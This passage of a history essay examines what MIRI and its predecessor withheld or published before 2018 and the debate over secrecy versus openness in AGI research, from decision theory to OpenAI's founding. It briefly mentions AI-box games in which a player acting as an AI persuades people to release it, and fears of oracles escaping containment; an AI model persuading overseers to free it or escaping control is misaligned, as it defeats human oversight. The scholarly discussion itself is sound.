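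The harm to the LessWrong community was harder to measure. Yudkowsky had taught its members not to accept claims on authority, and his essay on scarcity warned them against any organisation with robes and masks "unless they also show you the data". A reader who followed this advice could accept that a dangerous design should stay secret and still have no reason to believe that the Institute had one.

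## What did the Institute hold back, and what did it release, before 2018?

The Institute never published a list of what it was withholding. The evidence comes from papers, forum comments and later recollections, some much more reliable than others. This section calls an item documented if anyone can look up the thing itself, claimed if it rests on what somebody said about it, and inferred if nobody said it but other evidence points that way.

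### Timeless decision theory

The case with the most evidence is timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky talked about for some time before he explained it. Under this theory, a rational agent should choose as though it controlled the output of the abstract computation it is running, and therefore also the output of any other copy or simulation of that computation. This matters when something else in the world, such as a good prediction of the agent, depends on the same computation.

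The standard example is Newcomb's Problem. A player can take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box holding $1,000. A very good predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected the player to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected the player to take both. The choice can't change what is in the boxes, so someone who counts only the effects of an action will take both and get $1,000 more than the opaque box alone would give. An agent following Yudkowsky's theory notices that the predictor must have worked out the result of the agent's current reasoning, and takes only the opaque box. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, players who take only the opaque box win $990,000 on average, compared with $11,000 for players who take both.

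Yudkowsky (2010) claimed in *Timeless Decision Theory* that the theory also handles cases where an action is a symptom of something bad but doesn't cause it. In these cases the agent ignores the correlation, as common sense suggests it should. All of this concerns what to do once the agent can already predict the results of its actions. It doesn't explain how to build a machine that predicts well, which is most of what a careless builder would need.

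The reasons for the delay were mostly ordinary. In a comment on LessWrong before the theory was public, Yudkowsky called Newcomb's Problem a "solved problem" and said that a proper account would need a series of essays. He repeated an offer to write it up as a doctoral thesis for any university that would not make him take eight years of classes. A reader suggested that he publish it as a book and apply for a doctorate based on it. Yudkowsky replied that the universities he knew of gave such degrees only to their own former students.

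Yudkowsky stated the hope for a doctorate himself, but a second reason comes from Wei Dai, a cryptographer who took part in these discussions. Dai later reported that Yudkowsky was using decision theory as a problem to test people who might join a Friendly AI team. Publishing the answer would have made the test less useful.

In August 2009 Dai wrote in *Towards a New Decision Theory* that there seemed "little hope" of Yudkowsky publishing any time soon, so he put together an alternative from ideas on the forum and some of his own. He asked the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, which has access to its own source code and a record of everything it has seen, and must choose what to output. MIRI later counted the resulting approach, updateless decision theory, among the successors to Yudkowsky's.

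This is a small case of nearly independent rediscovery, though Dai knew that a solution was supposed to exist and which puzzles it was supposed to solve. A few remarks were enough for one able reader, and an insight about AGI might well leak in the same partial way, through remarks by people who are proud of it.

Within a week, Yudkowsky published an outline, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, which he offered as a list of starting ideas from which someone with the right background could recreate the theory. It opens with a complaint from Dai, who asked why Yudkowsky had not mentioned earlier that the theory was mainly about logical uncertainty (uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows). Dai said that mentioning it would have saved people a lot of time guessing. That lost time is a documented, though modest, harm from the silence.

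The outline did not satisfy one critic, who asked in *Has EY ever constructed AI of any form* whether there was something in "the SIAI vault" that he didn't know about, or whether it was all locked up in Yudkowsky's head. Yudkowsky replied that Dai and others had understood the theory from what he had written. He added that he had explained only a few of the things he already understood, for people who were actually interested, and that anything further was publicity. He therefore acknowledged having unpublished ideas, but here he blamed the effort of explaining them and did not mention danger.

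The full manuscript of 2010 is unfinished. In *Does anyone else agree that, as a piece of expository writing*, a reader described looking for the promised formal presentation of a timeless decision algorithm, failing to find it, and skipping to the end hoping for a conclusion, where a note said that the manuscript "was cut off here". It seems more likely that the algorithm is missing because the writer, who was also working on a book, hadn't finished the draft than because he considered it dangerous and held it back.

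Anna Salamon's recollection is the one piece of evidence that the Institute considered whether timeless decision theory was dangerous. Salamon worked there in those years and later sat on MIRI's board. In a remark MIRI published in 2018, she said the organisation had tried to make sure a later theory, logical induction, wasn't dangerous before releasing it, and "did something similar" with timeless decision theory. If she remembered correctly, timeless decision theory passed a safety check, but nobody seems to have described the check at the time.

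### A "weapon of math destruction"

In a 2011 LessWrong thread about the Institute's fundraising, a reader asked why anyone would keep decision theory secret. The reader could understand hiding direct steps towards an AI, since someone else might add the last 1 per cent to a design that was 99 per cent complete. But the reader thought that work meant to guarantee Friendliness should benefit from more people checking it, and that it seemed useless to anyone throwing together a quick AI.

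Dai answered by quoting an earlier remark of Yudkowsky's about reflective decision systems, which are agents that can reason about how they make decisions and rewrite that process. Yudkowsky thought that a constructive theory of such systems, one that shows how to build them, was "necessarily a constructive theory of seed AI". He called it "a weapon of math destruction", which people could use for destruction sooner than for any good purpose. Any value he saw in publicity was in explaining the problem.

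Here Yudkowsky applied the third premise of the argument for secrecy, in its strongest form, to a particular piece of mathematics. This also confirms that he had considered the rule of publishing questions and withholding answers.

Dai was not convinced. Researchers already had idealised models of intelligence, such as Solomonoff induction and AIXI, a mathematical description of an agent that considers every computable hypothesis about the world and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Neither can run on a real computer, and in Dai's view neither had helped much with building approximations that can. He expected a perfect solution to decision theory to help just as little, though he allowed that Yudkowsky might have an insight he lacked.

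Dai's comparison is a good one, and the history of AI since then mostly supports him. AIXI's inventor and his colleagues built toy systems from it, but large language models came from other research. The comparison is less decisive against the remark itself, which was about a theory for constructing such agents, because AIXI assumes unlimited computing power and so avoids much of the engineering. Whether a constructive theory would have been dangerous depends on how close it came to a program somebody could run, and nobody has produced such a theory to examine.

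Dai also wondered whether Yudkowsky had since changed his mind, because Yudkowsky had been writing up timeless decision theory for the public all along. Another participant replied that the warning was probably about a different subject, the theory of agents that modify themselves, and Dai seems to have accepted this. If so, the warning is not evidence that the Institute withheld timeless decision theory because it thought the theory was dangerous.

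Yudkowsky almost certainly did not have the weapon either. In the 2011 interview he still described reflective decision systems as future work. He planned to finish his book on rationality, study mathematics for at least a year, and then devote himself to the subject. He may have had partial results. In the comments under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* in 2008, he told Legg that he had "already worked out a handful of basic problems" that AGI researchers wanted to proceed without understanding. "Worked out" could mean that he had solved the problems or only identified them.

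Carl Shulman, then a researcher at the Institute, almost certainly wrote the 2011 comment about Yudkowsky's reluctance to release work relevant to AGI. Muehlhauser credits "Carl" with an argument that the same participant had made further up the thread, which was about the Institute's rigor. Responding to the charge that academics saw no high-quality research coming out of the Institute, Shulman blamed secrecy, along with trouble recruiting and the years Yudkowsky had spent on blogging and his book.

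Shulman was in a position to know about the reluctance and had little reason to invent it, but he gave no example of a result that Yudkowsky had held back. His comment is good evidence of the reluctance but weak evidence that there was much to withhold. With the decision theory, the one result that outsiders admired, the Institute's trouble was in explaining it. Shulman mentioned that the philosopher David Chalmers considered it a major advance and was frustrated that the Institute had not done more to communicate it to academics.

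In the same thread, Dai asked the Institute to publish the minutes of its board meetings. Muehlhauser objected that the arguments behind decisions were scattered over dozens of conversations, mostly outside the meetings, and that the Institute would have to spend a lot of time explaining them or face criticism for decisions that looked arbitrary. Shulman worried that frank remarks about possible speakers and employees would hurt people's feelings. Neither man mentioned AGI, and their reasons could apply to any organisation. Muehlhauser promised more openness in other ways, including monthly progress reports, and admitted that he was starting from close to zero.

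### Case by case

In *AI Risk and Opportunity*, the March 2012 post that opened his series on strategy, Muehlhauser also asked which open problems were safe to discuss. A researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute replied that he saw "little advantage" in restricting discussion of most of them, given what people had already published. He thought that people worried about AI should, for the moment, share anything they knew that made it safer, though they might have to do something else later.

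But even this was hard to apply to a particular proposal. The same researcher wanted to steer AGI projects towards oracles, AIs that only answer questions. Dai thought this dangerous "unless you do it in secret and can keep it secret", because once people knew how to build an oracle, some would fail to contain it or would turn it into an AI that acts on its own. The researcher said he was calling only for the first AGIs to be oracles, not for anyone to build them. That might allow a period in which people could see that superintelligence was possible and still run experiments. A third participant observed that Paul Christiano, a young researcher who later worked with MIRI, was already writing on a public blog about how to use an oracle safely.

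These people shared most of the Institute's assumptions but could not agree whether a safety proposal was safe to promote. A list of permitted topics, such as the one Muehlhauser proposed a few months later, would not have settled the question, because they disagreed about what other people would do with the idea.

By early 2013 the Institute was deciding whether to publish each result individually. Someone replying to a critique of its strategy had asked why it kept any research secret when it wanted others to use its safety mechanisms. The answer, almost certainly from Muehlhauser, was that the decision "must be made on a case-by-case basis". He was due to meet Yudkowsky and a few others the following week to decide whether to publish a particular piece of progress. He also wanted to build good relations with the leading AGI researchers and make Friendliness research available to them,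 but was wary of information hazards.

This is the clearest surviving evidence of a review in progress. Muehlhauser did not name the result, and no public account of the meeting seems to exist. It may have been Christiano's work on probabilistic logic, which had come out of a workshop in November 2012. Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that a sufficiently rich formal language can't define truth for its own sentences without contradiction. Christiano and his colleagues showed that a system could come very close to doing so if it assigned probabilities to its sentences, including sentences about those probabilities. This bears on how an AI might reason about itself, so it is the sort of result Yudkowsky would have wanted to think about before releasing.

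MIRI posted a draft in March 2013. Its subject and date suggest, but don't confirm, that it was the result discussed at the meeting, in which case the result was eventually published. The meeting may instead have been about something that was never published.

### The turn to published mathematics

Over the next two years MIRI published far more technical work than the Institute had in the previous ten. The first of the long-delayed "Open Problems in Friendly AI" came out in the spring of 2013 and dealt with the economics of self-improvement, which had been on Muehlhauser's list of safe topics. The second was much closer to the subject of Yudkowsky's warning.

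*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* introduces a paper by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff on agents that build successors with the same goals. They call a pattern of decision-making "tiling" if it reproduces itself. If an AI will replace itself only with a successor whose reasoning it can prove sound, Löb's theorem prevents it from choosing one that uses the same proof system, so the successor must use a weaker one. If each successor is one level weaker, an AI that starts with five levels can replace itself only five times.

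The paper contains some partial solutions. Yudkowsky acknowledged that nobody could yet describe a version that reasoned with probabilities, or a good one for an agent with limited computing power, and he thought the paper's logic was a poor fit for most of the real world. MIRI therefore released mainly a clear statement of the problem, much as his earlier remark would have allowed, along with some answers that nobody could have used to build anything.

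Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser explained the new direction to Karnofsky and two sceptical researchers in the October 2013 conversation published on Open Philanthropy's website. Yudkowsky's next task was to describe several open problems as quickly as possible, perhaps posting the first draft on Facebook. Others at MIRI were organising research workshops.

Muehlhauser said he had changed his mind at the beginning of the year and now thought MIRI should concentrate on technical work rather than strategy. He said that nobody else was going to make the technical progress, and that technical work attracted more brilliant people than strategy did and had more success with academics. All three reasons favour publishing, since mathematicians can't be drawn to a problem they have never heard of. MIRI gave a similar explanation in 2018, when it said it had not restricted most of its research years earlier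 because that would have made it harder to attract researchers and donors.

Yudkowsky had never expected much from showing results to "a random AGI project" that was about to destroy the world, because he thought a project could use them only if it had taken the danger seriously from the start. He was trying to gather people to do research, and publishing problems was a way to find them. Karnofsky wanted to know whether MIRI should still think mainly of building its own Friendly AI, rather than "putting out public goods".

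Yudkowsky estimated in that conversation that about 10 per cent of the work on a Friendly AI would go into specifying its ultimate goals. The other 90 per cent would go into getting the rest of the AI right, so that those goals kept working through every round of self-improvement. If so, most of the research MIRI needed might also help other people build an AGI, which was in tension with the new openness. Publishing the early problems carried little risk because they were far from a design, but on his view the risk would rise as the work succeeded.

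In 2014, MIRI published its first research agenda, the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*. It gives the familiar argument that a superintelligent AI would be dangerous by default, then sets out three challenges: making an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, specifying good goals formally, and getting the agent to cooperate with its programmers when they correct their mistakes.

By the end of 2014, any mathematician could read what MIRI considered the central problems and start work on them without asking permission. Two and a half years earlier, Muehlhauser had written that much of the technical agenda should stay secret. The publication may not have been a reversal, since MIRI may have released only the parts it thought safe, and nobody outside could compare the published agenda with the earlier one. The published agenda is also a list of questions.

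### Logical induction

The most celebrated result of this period was logical induction, which MIRI published in September 2016. It concerns how to be reasonably uncertain about mathematics. For example, the 10^100th digit of pi has a definite value, but nobody has calculated it, so a sensible person would give it a 10 per cent chance of being a seven. Standard probability theory cannot represent this uncertainty because it assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from its beliefs.

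A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns such probabilities and improves them as it runs. Each probability works like the price of a contract that pays $1 if the statement is true. MIRI's researchers proved that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits against these prices while risking only a limited amount. Suppose the algorithm kept pricing contracts on far-off digits being seven at 20 cents. A trader could sell them, pay out on one in ten, and make an average of 10 cents per contract indefinitely. So the price has to move towards 10 cents.

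The proof is elegant, but the algorithm is far too slow to be practical. Salamon called the work a moderate amount of mathematics with "no practical engineering at all", and remembered MIRI trying "paranoidly" to establish that it wasn't dangerous before releasing it. The evidence for this check is Salamon's account, which doesn't describe what the check consisted of, how long it took or what would have counted as failing.

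Her word for it suggests that she thought the worry was excessive in this case. But the worry was consistent with the Institute's beliefs, since an efficient way to guess at unproved mathematics would be useful to almost any AI, and somebody might have found one by starting from the slow version. Two years later, MIRI said that people working in machine learning were not using logical induction. By then it had been public long enough for someone to find an obvious application, though perhaps not a subtle one.

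MIRI was also doing work that it did not publish. In 2018 it described new lines of research and said it would not share the technical details any time soon. MIRI researcher Benya Fallenstein had begun a predecessor of this research about three years earlier, so some of what MIRI withheld under the new policy must date from the years when it looked most open. MIRI described the work as a search for more understandable foundations for AI and did not expect the resulting algorithms to distinguish pictures of cats from other pictures in the near future.

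### Has a withheld insight ever come to light?

| Date | Item | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Yudkowsky has worked out "a handful of basic problems" | Claimed by him; details unknown |
| 2009–2010 | Release of timeless decision theory, in outline and then as an unfinished manuscript | Documented |
| By 2010 | Safety check on timeless decision theory | Claimed by Salamon, in 2018 |
| 2011 | Yudkowsky reluctant to release work relevant to AGI | Claimed by a colleague, without an example |
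| Early 2013 | Meeting on whether to publish one result | Claimed at the time; result and outcome unknown |
| 2013–2014 | Release of the open problems and the research agenda | Documented |
| About 2015–2017 | Early work on the research lines that MIRI kept private in 2018 | Inferred from MIRI's later account |
| 2016 | Release of logical induction | Documented |
| By 2016 | Safety check on logical induction | Claimed by Salamon, in 2018 |

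No withheld capabilities insight from the Institute or MIRI is publicly known. Nobody has leaked one. Nor does anyone there appear to have shown, after other people published an important idea in AI, that the organisation had it first. (Yudkowsky also never published the transcripts of his "AI-box" games, in which he played an AI and persuaded people to let it out, but the reason he gave was that he wanted people to respect dangers they had not thought of.)

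No example is known, which could mean that there was nothing to find or that the secrecy worked. The record can't show which, and it is bound to make the organisation look more open than it was. Outsiders got a paper, and sometimes a story about the review, when a review ended in publication, but they would normally have got neither when it ended in a decision not to publish. The meeting of early 2013 is known only because Muehlhauser mentioned it beforehand.

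## Can a secret AI project be checked or held to account?

Critics could object to the Institute's secrecy without knowing what it was hiding. A closed team might make a fatal mistake that an outsider would have caught. It might have no research worth hiding and use secrecy as an excuse. Or it might succeed, and then a few unelected people would decide everyone's future. Some of the best versions of these objections came from people who shared most of the Institute's beliefs about AI.

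### Who would catch a fatal mistake?

Around the time the Institute became MIRI, LessWrong readers discussed a post about scientists who had hidden or destroyed dangerous work. One commenter took the post as a defence of the Institute and argued that secrecy defeated the Institute's purpose. The commenter thought that someone else would almost certainly build the first AGI, and that safety research would help only if that person could read it. The commenter therefore wanted the Institute to publish as much as possible, especially to people who might be building AIs. Even if the Institute built the first AGI, the commenter thought it had a negligible chance of getting the design right in secret.

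Another reader proposed a rule for deciding whether to publish. Researchers should publish if the expected harm is low. If it is high, they should consider how many people work in the field. In a crowded field, someone else will probably find the same thing soon, so publishing at least part of it may start a useful discussion of the risks. In a nearly empty field, silence may work. The commenter asked how likely a dangerous breakthrough was in a field that attracted so little interest. The question matters because, under this rule, researchers would keep secrets mainly in fields where such breakthroughs seem least likely. They do happen, however. Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, when hardly anyone was looking for one, and later assigned his patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

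Vladimir Nesov had responded to a similar objection in an older discussion. A critic gave Yudkowsky less than a one-in-a-billion chance of playing a critical role in a successful Friendly AI project, and wanted the Institute to work with existing institutions rather than alone. Nesov asked whether this meant the job needed a billion researchers of Yudkowsky's ability. Another reader answered that chances don't add up like that, since one person has very little chance of getting a couch down the stairs, but two will probably manage it. In the same way, this reader argued, a large research community might well solve a problem that each of its members would almost certainly fail to solve alone.

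Nesov accepted this and agreed that a larger community would help, though he doubted that academics would understand what the problem was. He worried most about what he called the end-game, when the tools from Friendly AI research would make it relatively easy to build an AGI with arbitrary goals. He wrote that secrecy might make a working theory harder to reach, but that open research would still be the wrong choice if it made the danger correspondingly worse.

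Suppose a closed project has a 10 per cent chance of completing its theory, and a 50 per cent chance that nobody builds a lethal AGI first. Its overall chance of success is 5 per cent. If openness doubles the first chance to 20 per cent, it improves the overall chance only when the second stays above 25 per cent. These numbers are invented, and multiplying them assumes that the two chances are independent. But the example shows that Nesov's reply works only if openness helps careless builders more than it helps the theory.

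Nesov was not sure how far his own reply applied. He thought it might be safe to publish a formal definition of what humans want, since mathematicians can state a conjecture precisely without knowing how to prove it. But he also thought someone with enough time and computing power might start a self-improving AI from the definition alone.

The reply also depends on a closed team knowing when its theory is finished. Dai questioned this in the 2011 thread about the Institute's fundraising. Shulman had said that one purpose of a small team was to assemble people who could abandon a line of research they couldn't show was safe. With the right members, he expected a failed project to produce nothing rather than a disaster. Dai feared that the team might instead accept a flawed proof that its design was safe, or a valid proof that used a wrong formal definition of "safe".

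Dai said that this happens a lot in cryptography, even after decades of work on how to prove that a system is secure. Another reader pointed out that proofs about ordinary algorithms seem to fail less often. Dai suggested that this was because people can test an algorithm and discard it if it doesn't work, and because it is easier to define correctness for an algorithm than security for a cryptographic system. He thought Friendliness looked even worse than security on both counts.

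Nesov replied that a team of people like him would be very unlikely to produce an unfriendly AI, because he knew when he understood something and when he didn't. He may be right about himself, but his confidence can't reassure anyone else, since the cryptographers who published faulty proofs presumably also thought they understood them.

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wanted anyone to be able to inspect the design. In his 2008 paper *Open Source AI*, he pointed out that mathematical proofs often contain errors and that open publication is the best way to find them. A large community could also check that the program met the conditions in the proof.

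Hibbard doubted that Friendliness could be proved at all. Legg had argued in 2006 that nobody can prove what an AI will achieve in the physical world, and Yudkowsky had answered that he wanted to prove only that its intentions would stay friendly. Hibbard objected that intentions have to exist in a physical machine, so a proof about them is also a proof about the physical world. He was right, but engineers often prove that a program will work if the hardware meets its specifications. A conditional proof of Friendliness would still be very valuable. It would also give outsiders more to check, because someone has to examine whether the conditions hold.

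A closed team could get some of this benefit by inviting a few experts to read its proofs. But cryptographers have often found flaws only after years of attacks by people the designers did not choose. On catching mistakes alone, the critics have the stronger argument. Nesov doesn't dispute this in his reply, but argues that catching more mistakes may not outweigh the drawbacks of openness.

### Dangerous results, or none?

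In the 2012 thread under Muehlhauser's plan for building towards a Friendly AI team, commenters were more worried about the Institute's reputation. One thought a team of its own would turn the Institute into a competitor of other AGI projects, which could then dismiss its warnings as self-serving. Another suggested it would gain respect if it showed some knowledge of AGI design. To do that, it would have to publish some of its AGI work.

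The reader who feared that secrecy would put off donors imagined a conversation with one. The donor asks who is on the team and hears that the Institute is training high-school students because it couldn't find any researchers it trusted. The project's leader has written about rationality and has also written some excellent Harry Potter fan fiction. When the donor asks how the work is going, the Institute says the best part is that everything is secret, and the donor backs slowly away.

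Another commenter turned this caricature into a serious argument. If the Institute were only outsiders philosophising about AI, its best course would be to claim that its research was too dangerous to publish. Donors would therefore hear the same claim whether or not a group had made a dangerous discovery.

Bayes's theorem, which Yudkowsky had spent years teaching these readers, shows how little a group gains by saying its work is too dangerous to disclose. Suppose an outsider thinks that one secretive group in twenty has a real discovery. If groups with and without discoveries are equally likely to say this, hearing it leaves the outsider's estimate at 5 per cent. Now suppose the group produces evidence that 80 per cent of groups with real discoveries could produce, but only 10 per cent of the others could. The odds rise eightfold, from 1:19 to 8:19, and the probability rises to about 30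 per cent. The claim of danger is therefore worthless as evidence of a discovery, but a secretive group might still find better evidence to offer.

The Institute could not rely on its standing with academics. One participant in the 2011 discussion of its rigor argued that AI researchers ought to be able to recognise its good work, yet they were not doing so. The participant's reason was that Yudkowsky had said most of what Friendly AI needed was a rigorous understanding of AGI. The argument is fair, but the Institute kept such work away from AI researchers because of that same premise.

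Even Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder and donor to the Institute, said he knew little about its research output when GiveWell (2011) asked him whether it had produced papers or tools likely to help make AI friendly. He said its most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem. He also quoted a Google researcher who had told AI developers to listen to Yudkowsky, however annoying they found it to admit he was right. Both endorsements were for ideas the Institute had published.

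In 2012, Holden Karnofsky explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the Institute to donors. He had spent more time on the Institute than anyone else at GiveWell. This suggests that careful attention from a willing outsider was not enough to secure a recommendation, though secrecy may not have been the reason.

The best reply to all this is that people's doubts don't make a dangerous idea safer. If an insight could help someone destroy the world, hiding it is worth losing donors. The Institute also didn't have to convince everybody. In a later exchange, someone suggested that a single donor could fund some versions of a Friendly AI team fairly discreetly. That would solve the funding problem, but it would leave one rich person as the only outsider able to ask questions.

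A closed group can show that its members are able by publishing results that are difficult but of no use to AI builders. Niccolò Tartaglia did something similar in 1535, when he won a public mathematics contest by solving thirty problems that all depended on cubic equations, without showing anyone his method. Spectators could easily check answers that they could not have found themselves. An AGI team would have to avoid problems that depended on its real discovery, because solving them would show rivals that the discovery was possible. But solving problems that have nothing to do with AGI proves only that the team is talented.

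The team can also let a trusted reviewer read the hidden work and report whether it is important, without saying what it is. This is stronger evidence, but outsiders have to trust the reviewer's judgement and the team has to trust the reviewer not to leak the work. Adding reviewers makes the verdict more credible but also makes a leak more likely. Tartaglia eventually told his method to Girolamo Cardano, who swore to keep it secret but published it in 1545 after learning that another mathematician had found it before Tartaglia.

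A group can avoid that risk by publishing a dated commitment to a sealed document. It runs the document through a hash function, a procedure that turns any text into a short string of characters, and publishes the string. Nobody can recover the document from the string, and in practice nobody can write a different document that produces the same one. The group should first add some random characters to the document, or others could test guesses about its contents. If someone else publishes the idea ten years later, the group can release its document, and anyone can confirm that it existed when the string was published.

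Before 2018, nobody at the Institute or MIRI appears to have shown that the organization had an important idea first. Committing to an idea in a sealed document would address that gap, but it is little help to a donor who has to decide now, because the document proves nothing until somebody opens it. A group would also have to announce how many documents it had sealed, since it could otherwise seal a hundred guesses and open only the correct one.

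### Who chooses the AI's values?

Hibbard was less interested in whether the Institute had anything than in what would happen if someone did. In a mailing-list reply on 10 May 2003, Yudkowsky quoted Hibbard's case at length and answered it. Hibbard called it a "fundamental error" to leave politics out of the analysis of safe AI. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky had expected any regulations from Congress to be completely unworkable, and had relied instead on the most advanced projects having the brightest researchers, who would be the most likely to handle the problem well. Hibbard thought history showed that trusting anyone's good intentions was dangerous.

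Hibbard thought that the corporations and governments that built the most powerful AIs, rather than researchers, would choose the AIs' values, and that they would choose profit or military power. A researcher with a breakthrough might publish it, sell it or work for hire, and in each case a wealthy organisation would end up with it. A government might also seize the work and forbid publication, as he said had happened with cryptography in the 1970s. Hibbard therefore wanted a strong public movement to demand regulation, and an agency to monitor AI development and enforce the rules.

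Yudkowsky replied that there was "nothing to fight over", because anyone who knew how to give an AI any chosen set of values would also know how to give it values that represented humanity fairly. In his view, the difficult part was making an AI that had the intended values at all. A company that tried to build an AI to maximise profit had not understood the problem, and the danger was that it might destroy the world by accident, rather than rule it. He also thought it hopeless to force Friendliness on builders who didn't want it, since even willing ones would find it so hard to achieve.

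He traced the disagreement to six assumptions that he attributed to Hibbard and rejected himself. The first three were that AIs are tools that amplify their users' goals, that everyone has much the same theory, so power depends on computing resources, and that there will be no hard takeoff. The other three were that giving an AI a particular morality is easy, that officials can look at a design and tell whether it is safe, and that the public has more to lose from designers with the wrong interests than from less competent ones.

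Some of Hibbard's predictions have held up well. He expected the most powerful AIs to run on computers that cost $5 billion rather than on researchers' desktops, and he thought the dangerous ones would form close personal relationships with huge numbers of people. Companies now spend sums like that on computing for chatbots with hundreds of millions of users. Yudkowsky's view of inspection has held up better than Hibbard's, since nobody can yet reliably determine a large AI system's values by examining it.

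But his main answer assumes that anyone competent enough to control a superintelligence will also be decent enough to use it well. This is close to his claim in 2000 that anyone bright enough to build part of Aicore could steer for themselves, and he had little more evidence for it in 2003. A person can understand a moral theory thoroughly and still prefer to be in charge. Even if he was right, the public would still want to know whether a particular team was competent, and it can't find that out if the team is secret.

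In his 2008 paper, Hibbard added open source to his demands. He compared AI designers to elected officials and company directors, who act on behalf of others but may serve themselves instead. The usual protection against such corruption is transparency. Because AI would affect everyone, he argued, its designers were in effect humanity's agents whether they liked it or not, and humanity was entitled to see the design. Hibbard wanted open code as a check on the engineers, whereas Yudkowsky had wanted it in 2000 as a check on the Institute's board.

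Hibbard found the Institute's politics puzzling. Yudkowsky had expressed contempt for public opinion but insisted that AI designs must obey strict constraints, and Hibbard asked who would enforce these if not a government. He wondered whether the Institute meant to build an AI that took control of the world before governments could react. He also acknowledged that the Institute's leadership was becoming more varied. Goertzel had become its director of research in 2007, and under him it was sponsoring OpenCog, an open-source AGI project, in the same year that Yudkowsky was explaining why a careless builder could kill everyone.

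Hibbard admitted that open source might help malicious or incompetent people. He answered that good people should build AI faster, and that their AIs should then stop the bad ones. He didn't expect a hard takeoff. He thought even a human-level AI might need years or decades to learn from the world, and in that time democratic governments could use their greater resources to win the race with an open design. This plan would fail if the takeoff took only a week.

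He had a good answer to people who compared AI with nuclear weapons. An elite that keeps the bomb to itself has reasons not to use it, because a bomb destroys the wealth and legitimacy the elite depends on, but the same elite could use a powerful AI every day and grow stronger. The precedent of the Manhattan Project may therefore justify hiding a design from enemies, but it gives much less reason to trust the people who hold the secret.

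The Institute's own reasoning could lead to a similar demand. In the 2011 thread, Salamon said that detailed public discussion of strategy would alienate some people. One reader replied angrily that the Institute would not release an AI from its box because of a few friendly conversations, so donors should not trust a small group of humans on that basis either. The reader wanted the Institute's members either to prove that they were friendly or to make all their work transparent. Humans can't prove this, and another reader pointed out that almost any strategy will offend someone. Still, a group that believes in preparing for the worst case can hardly object when others apply the same standard to it.

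Full transparency is hard to achieve. When Dai asked for the minutes of board meetings, one participant predicted that publishing them would move the serious discussions to informal conversations beforehand and make the minutes "a work of fiction".

### Would openness prevent a monopoly?

Tim Tyler, a frequent commenter on LessWrong, blamed secrecy for the danger that one group would get far ahead. He argued that closed products in the computer industry had often led to monopolies that were good for the seller and bad for everyone else. If one organisation with dubious values came to dominate AI, he thought it would probably be because people in the field had kept secrets.

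Another commenter disagreed, arguing that if only the well-meaning groups publish, the other groups will have everybody's ideas while the well-meaning groups have only their own.

Tyler thought the well-meaning groups would gain more than they lost. A group that shares valuable work gives something up, so sharing is a believable sign of good intentions, and groups that share can find each other and cooperate. A group that takes the code and gives nothing back shows that it is selfish and gets no technical help. Many open-source projects work roughly this way, and the reply is reasonable if AGI needs years of cooperation. The reply fails if the published code is nearly enough to build AGI, because someone that close to finishing doesn't need technical help.

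He also thought much of the secret was impossible to keep. He estimated that about 80 per cent of the technical problem was inductive inference, or predicting what comes next from what came before, and he expected every mobile device to contain software for it soon. He was right that prediction would be important, and the basic method behind large language models is public. But their makers keep many details to themselves, so they have been able to share the main idea and compete on the rest.

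Tyler's opponent feared good people who made mistakes more than bad people, because the bad ones "just want to rule the Earth for a little while", whereas the good ones wanted to fix the goals of the whole universe. Tyler thought that an AI working properly for someone else was a bigger risk to most individuals than an accident. This is perhaps the deepest disagreement in the debate, since each additional builder increases the danger of an accident but may reduce the danger of a tyrant.

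### Dr. Good, Dr. Amoral and OpenAI

At the end of 2015, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others announced OpenAI and told the journalist Steven Levy that its work would be available to everyone. If someone used an AI for evil, they expected the many AIs in other people's hands to stop it. The blogger Scott Alexander (2015) answered them within a week in *Should AI Be Open?*

He began with a parable in which the world's elites in the 1920s fear that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb. They discover a kind that anyone can make from the parts of a Model T Ford, but a slight mistake in building it usually blows up half the world. To prevent a monopoly, they send instructions to every household, and within a week both hemispheres have been destroyed.

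Alexander thought the founders were worrying about the wrong kind of person. He would be delighted if an evil person controlled the first superintelligence, because it would mean that somebody could control it. He feared a race between Dr. Good, who tests her AI for as long as it takes, and Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first. With less work to do, Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. Dr. Good hopes that the best researchers will join her and put her far ahead. But if she publishes, Dr. Amoral can download her work and switch it on while she is still testing, so the most careless person in the world determines how soon the AI is used.

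This is the Institute's argument about careless builders, but Alexander stated it much more clearly and was more explicit about its conditions. He allowed that openness makes sense if AI improves slowly and is easy to control, because it stops one group from gaining too much power. He argued that openness is disastrous if takeoff is fast and control is hard. If takeoff is fast but control is easy, the evil genius is a real threat, and giving him the research is still a mistake. Alexander said little about a slow takeoff with AIs that are hard to control. In that case, openness would let more people study the failures, but it would also give more people access to the failing systems.

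His weakest arguments were about power. He compared a company with a monopoly on AI to Microsoft, which people once feared but rivals later overtook, and he trusted governments to break up any company that became too strong. He wrote of a company secretly becoming stronger than the government, "So Google takes over the world? Fine." He preferred constitutional government, but he did not think tyranny was comparable to extinction. Someone who considers extinction unlikely, or permanent tyranny nearly as bad, will weigh the two risks differently.

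He also assumes that we know which doctor is which. Dr. Good should keep her work secret, but a secretive Dr. Amoral would claim to be Dr. Good, and might believe it.

The essay reached OpenAI's founders quickly. On 2 January 2016, Musk forwarded them an email that linked to Alexander's essay and warned that open-sourcing AI might increase the risk to the world. The published copy conceals the sender's name. Ilya Sutskever, one of the founders, replied within an hour. He restated the essay's concern that if a hard takeoff happens and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, openness helps an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware. He thought it would make sense for OpenAI to become "less open" as it came closer to building AI. He took the "Open" in the name to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and thought it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk answered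 "Yup" to Sutskever's email.

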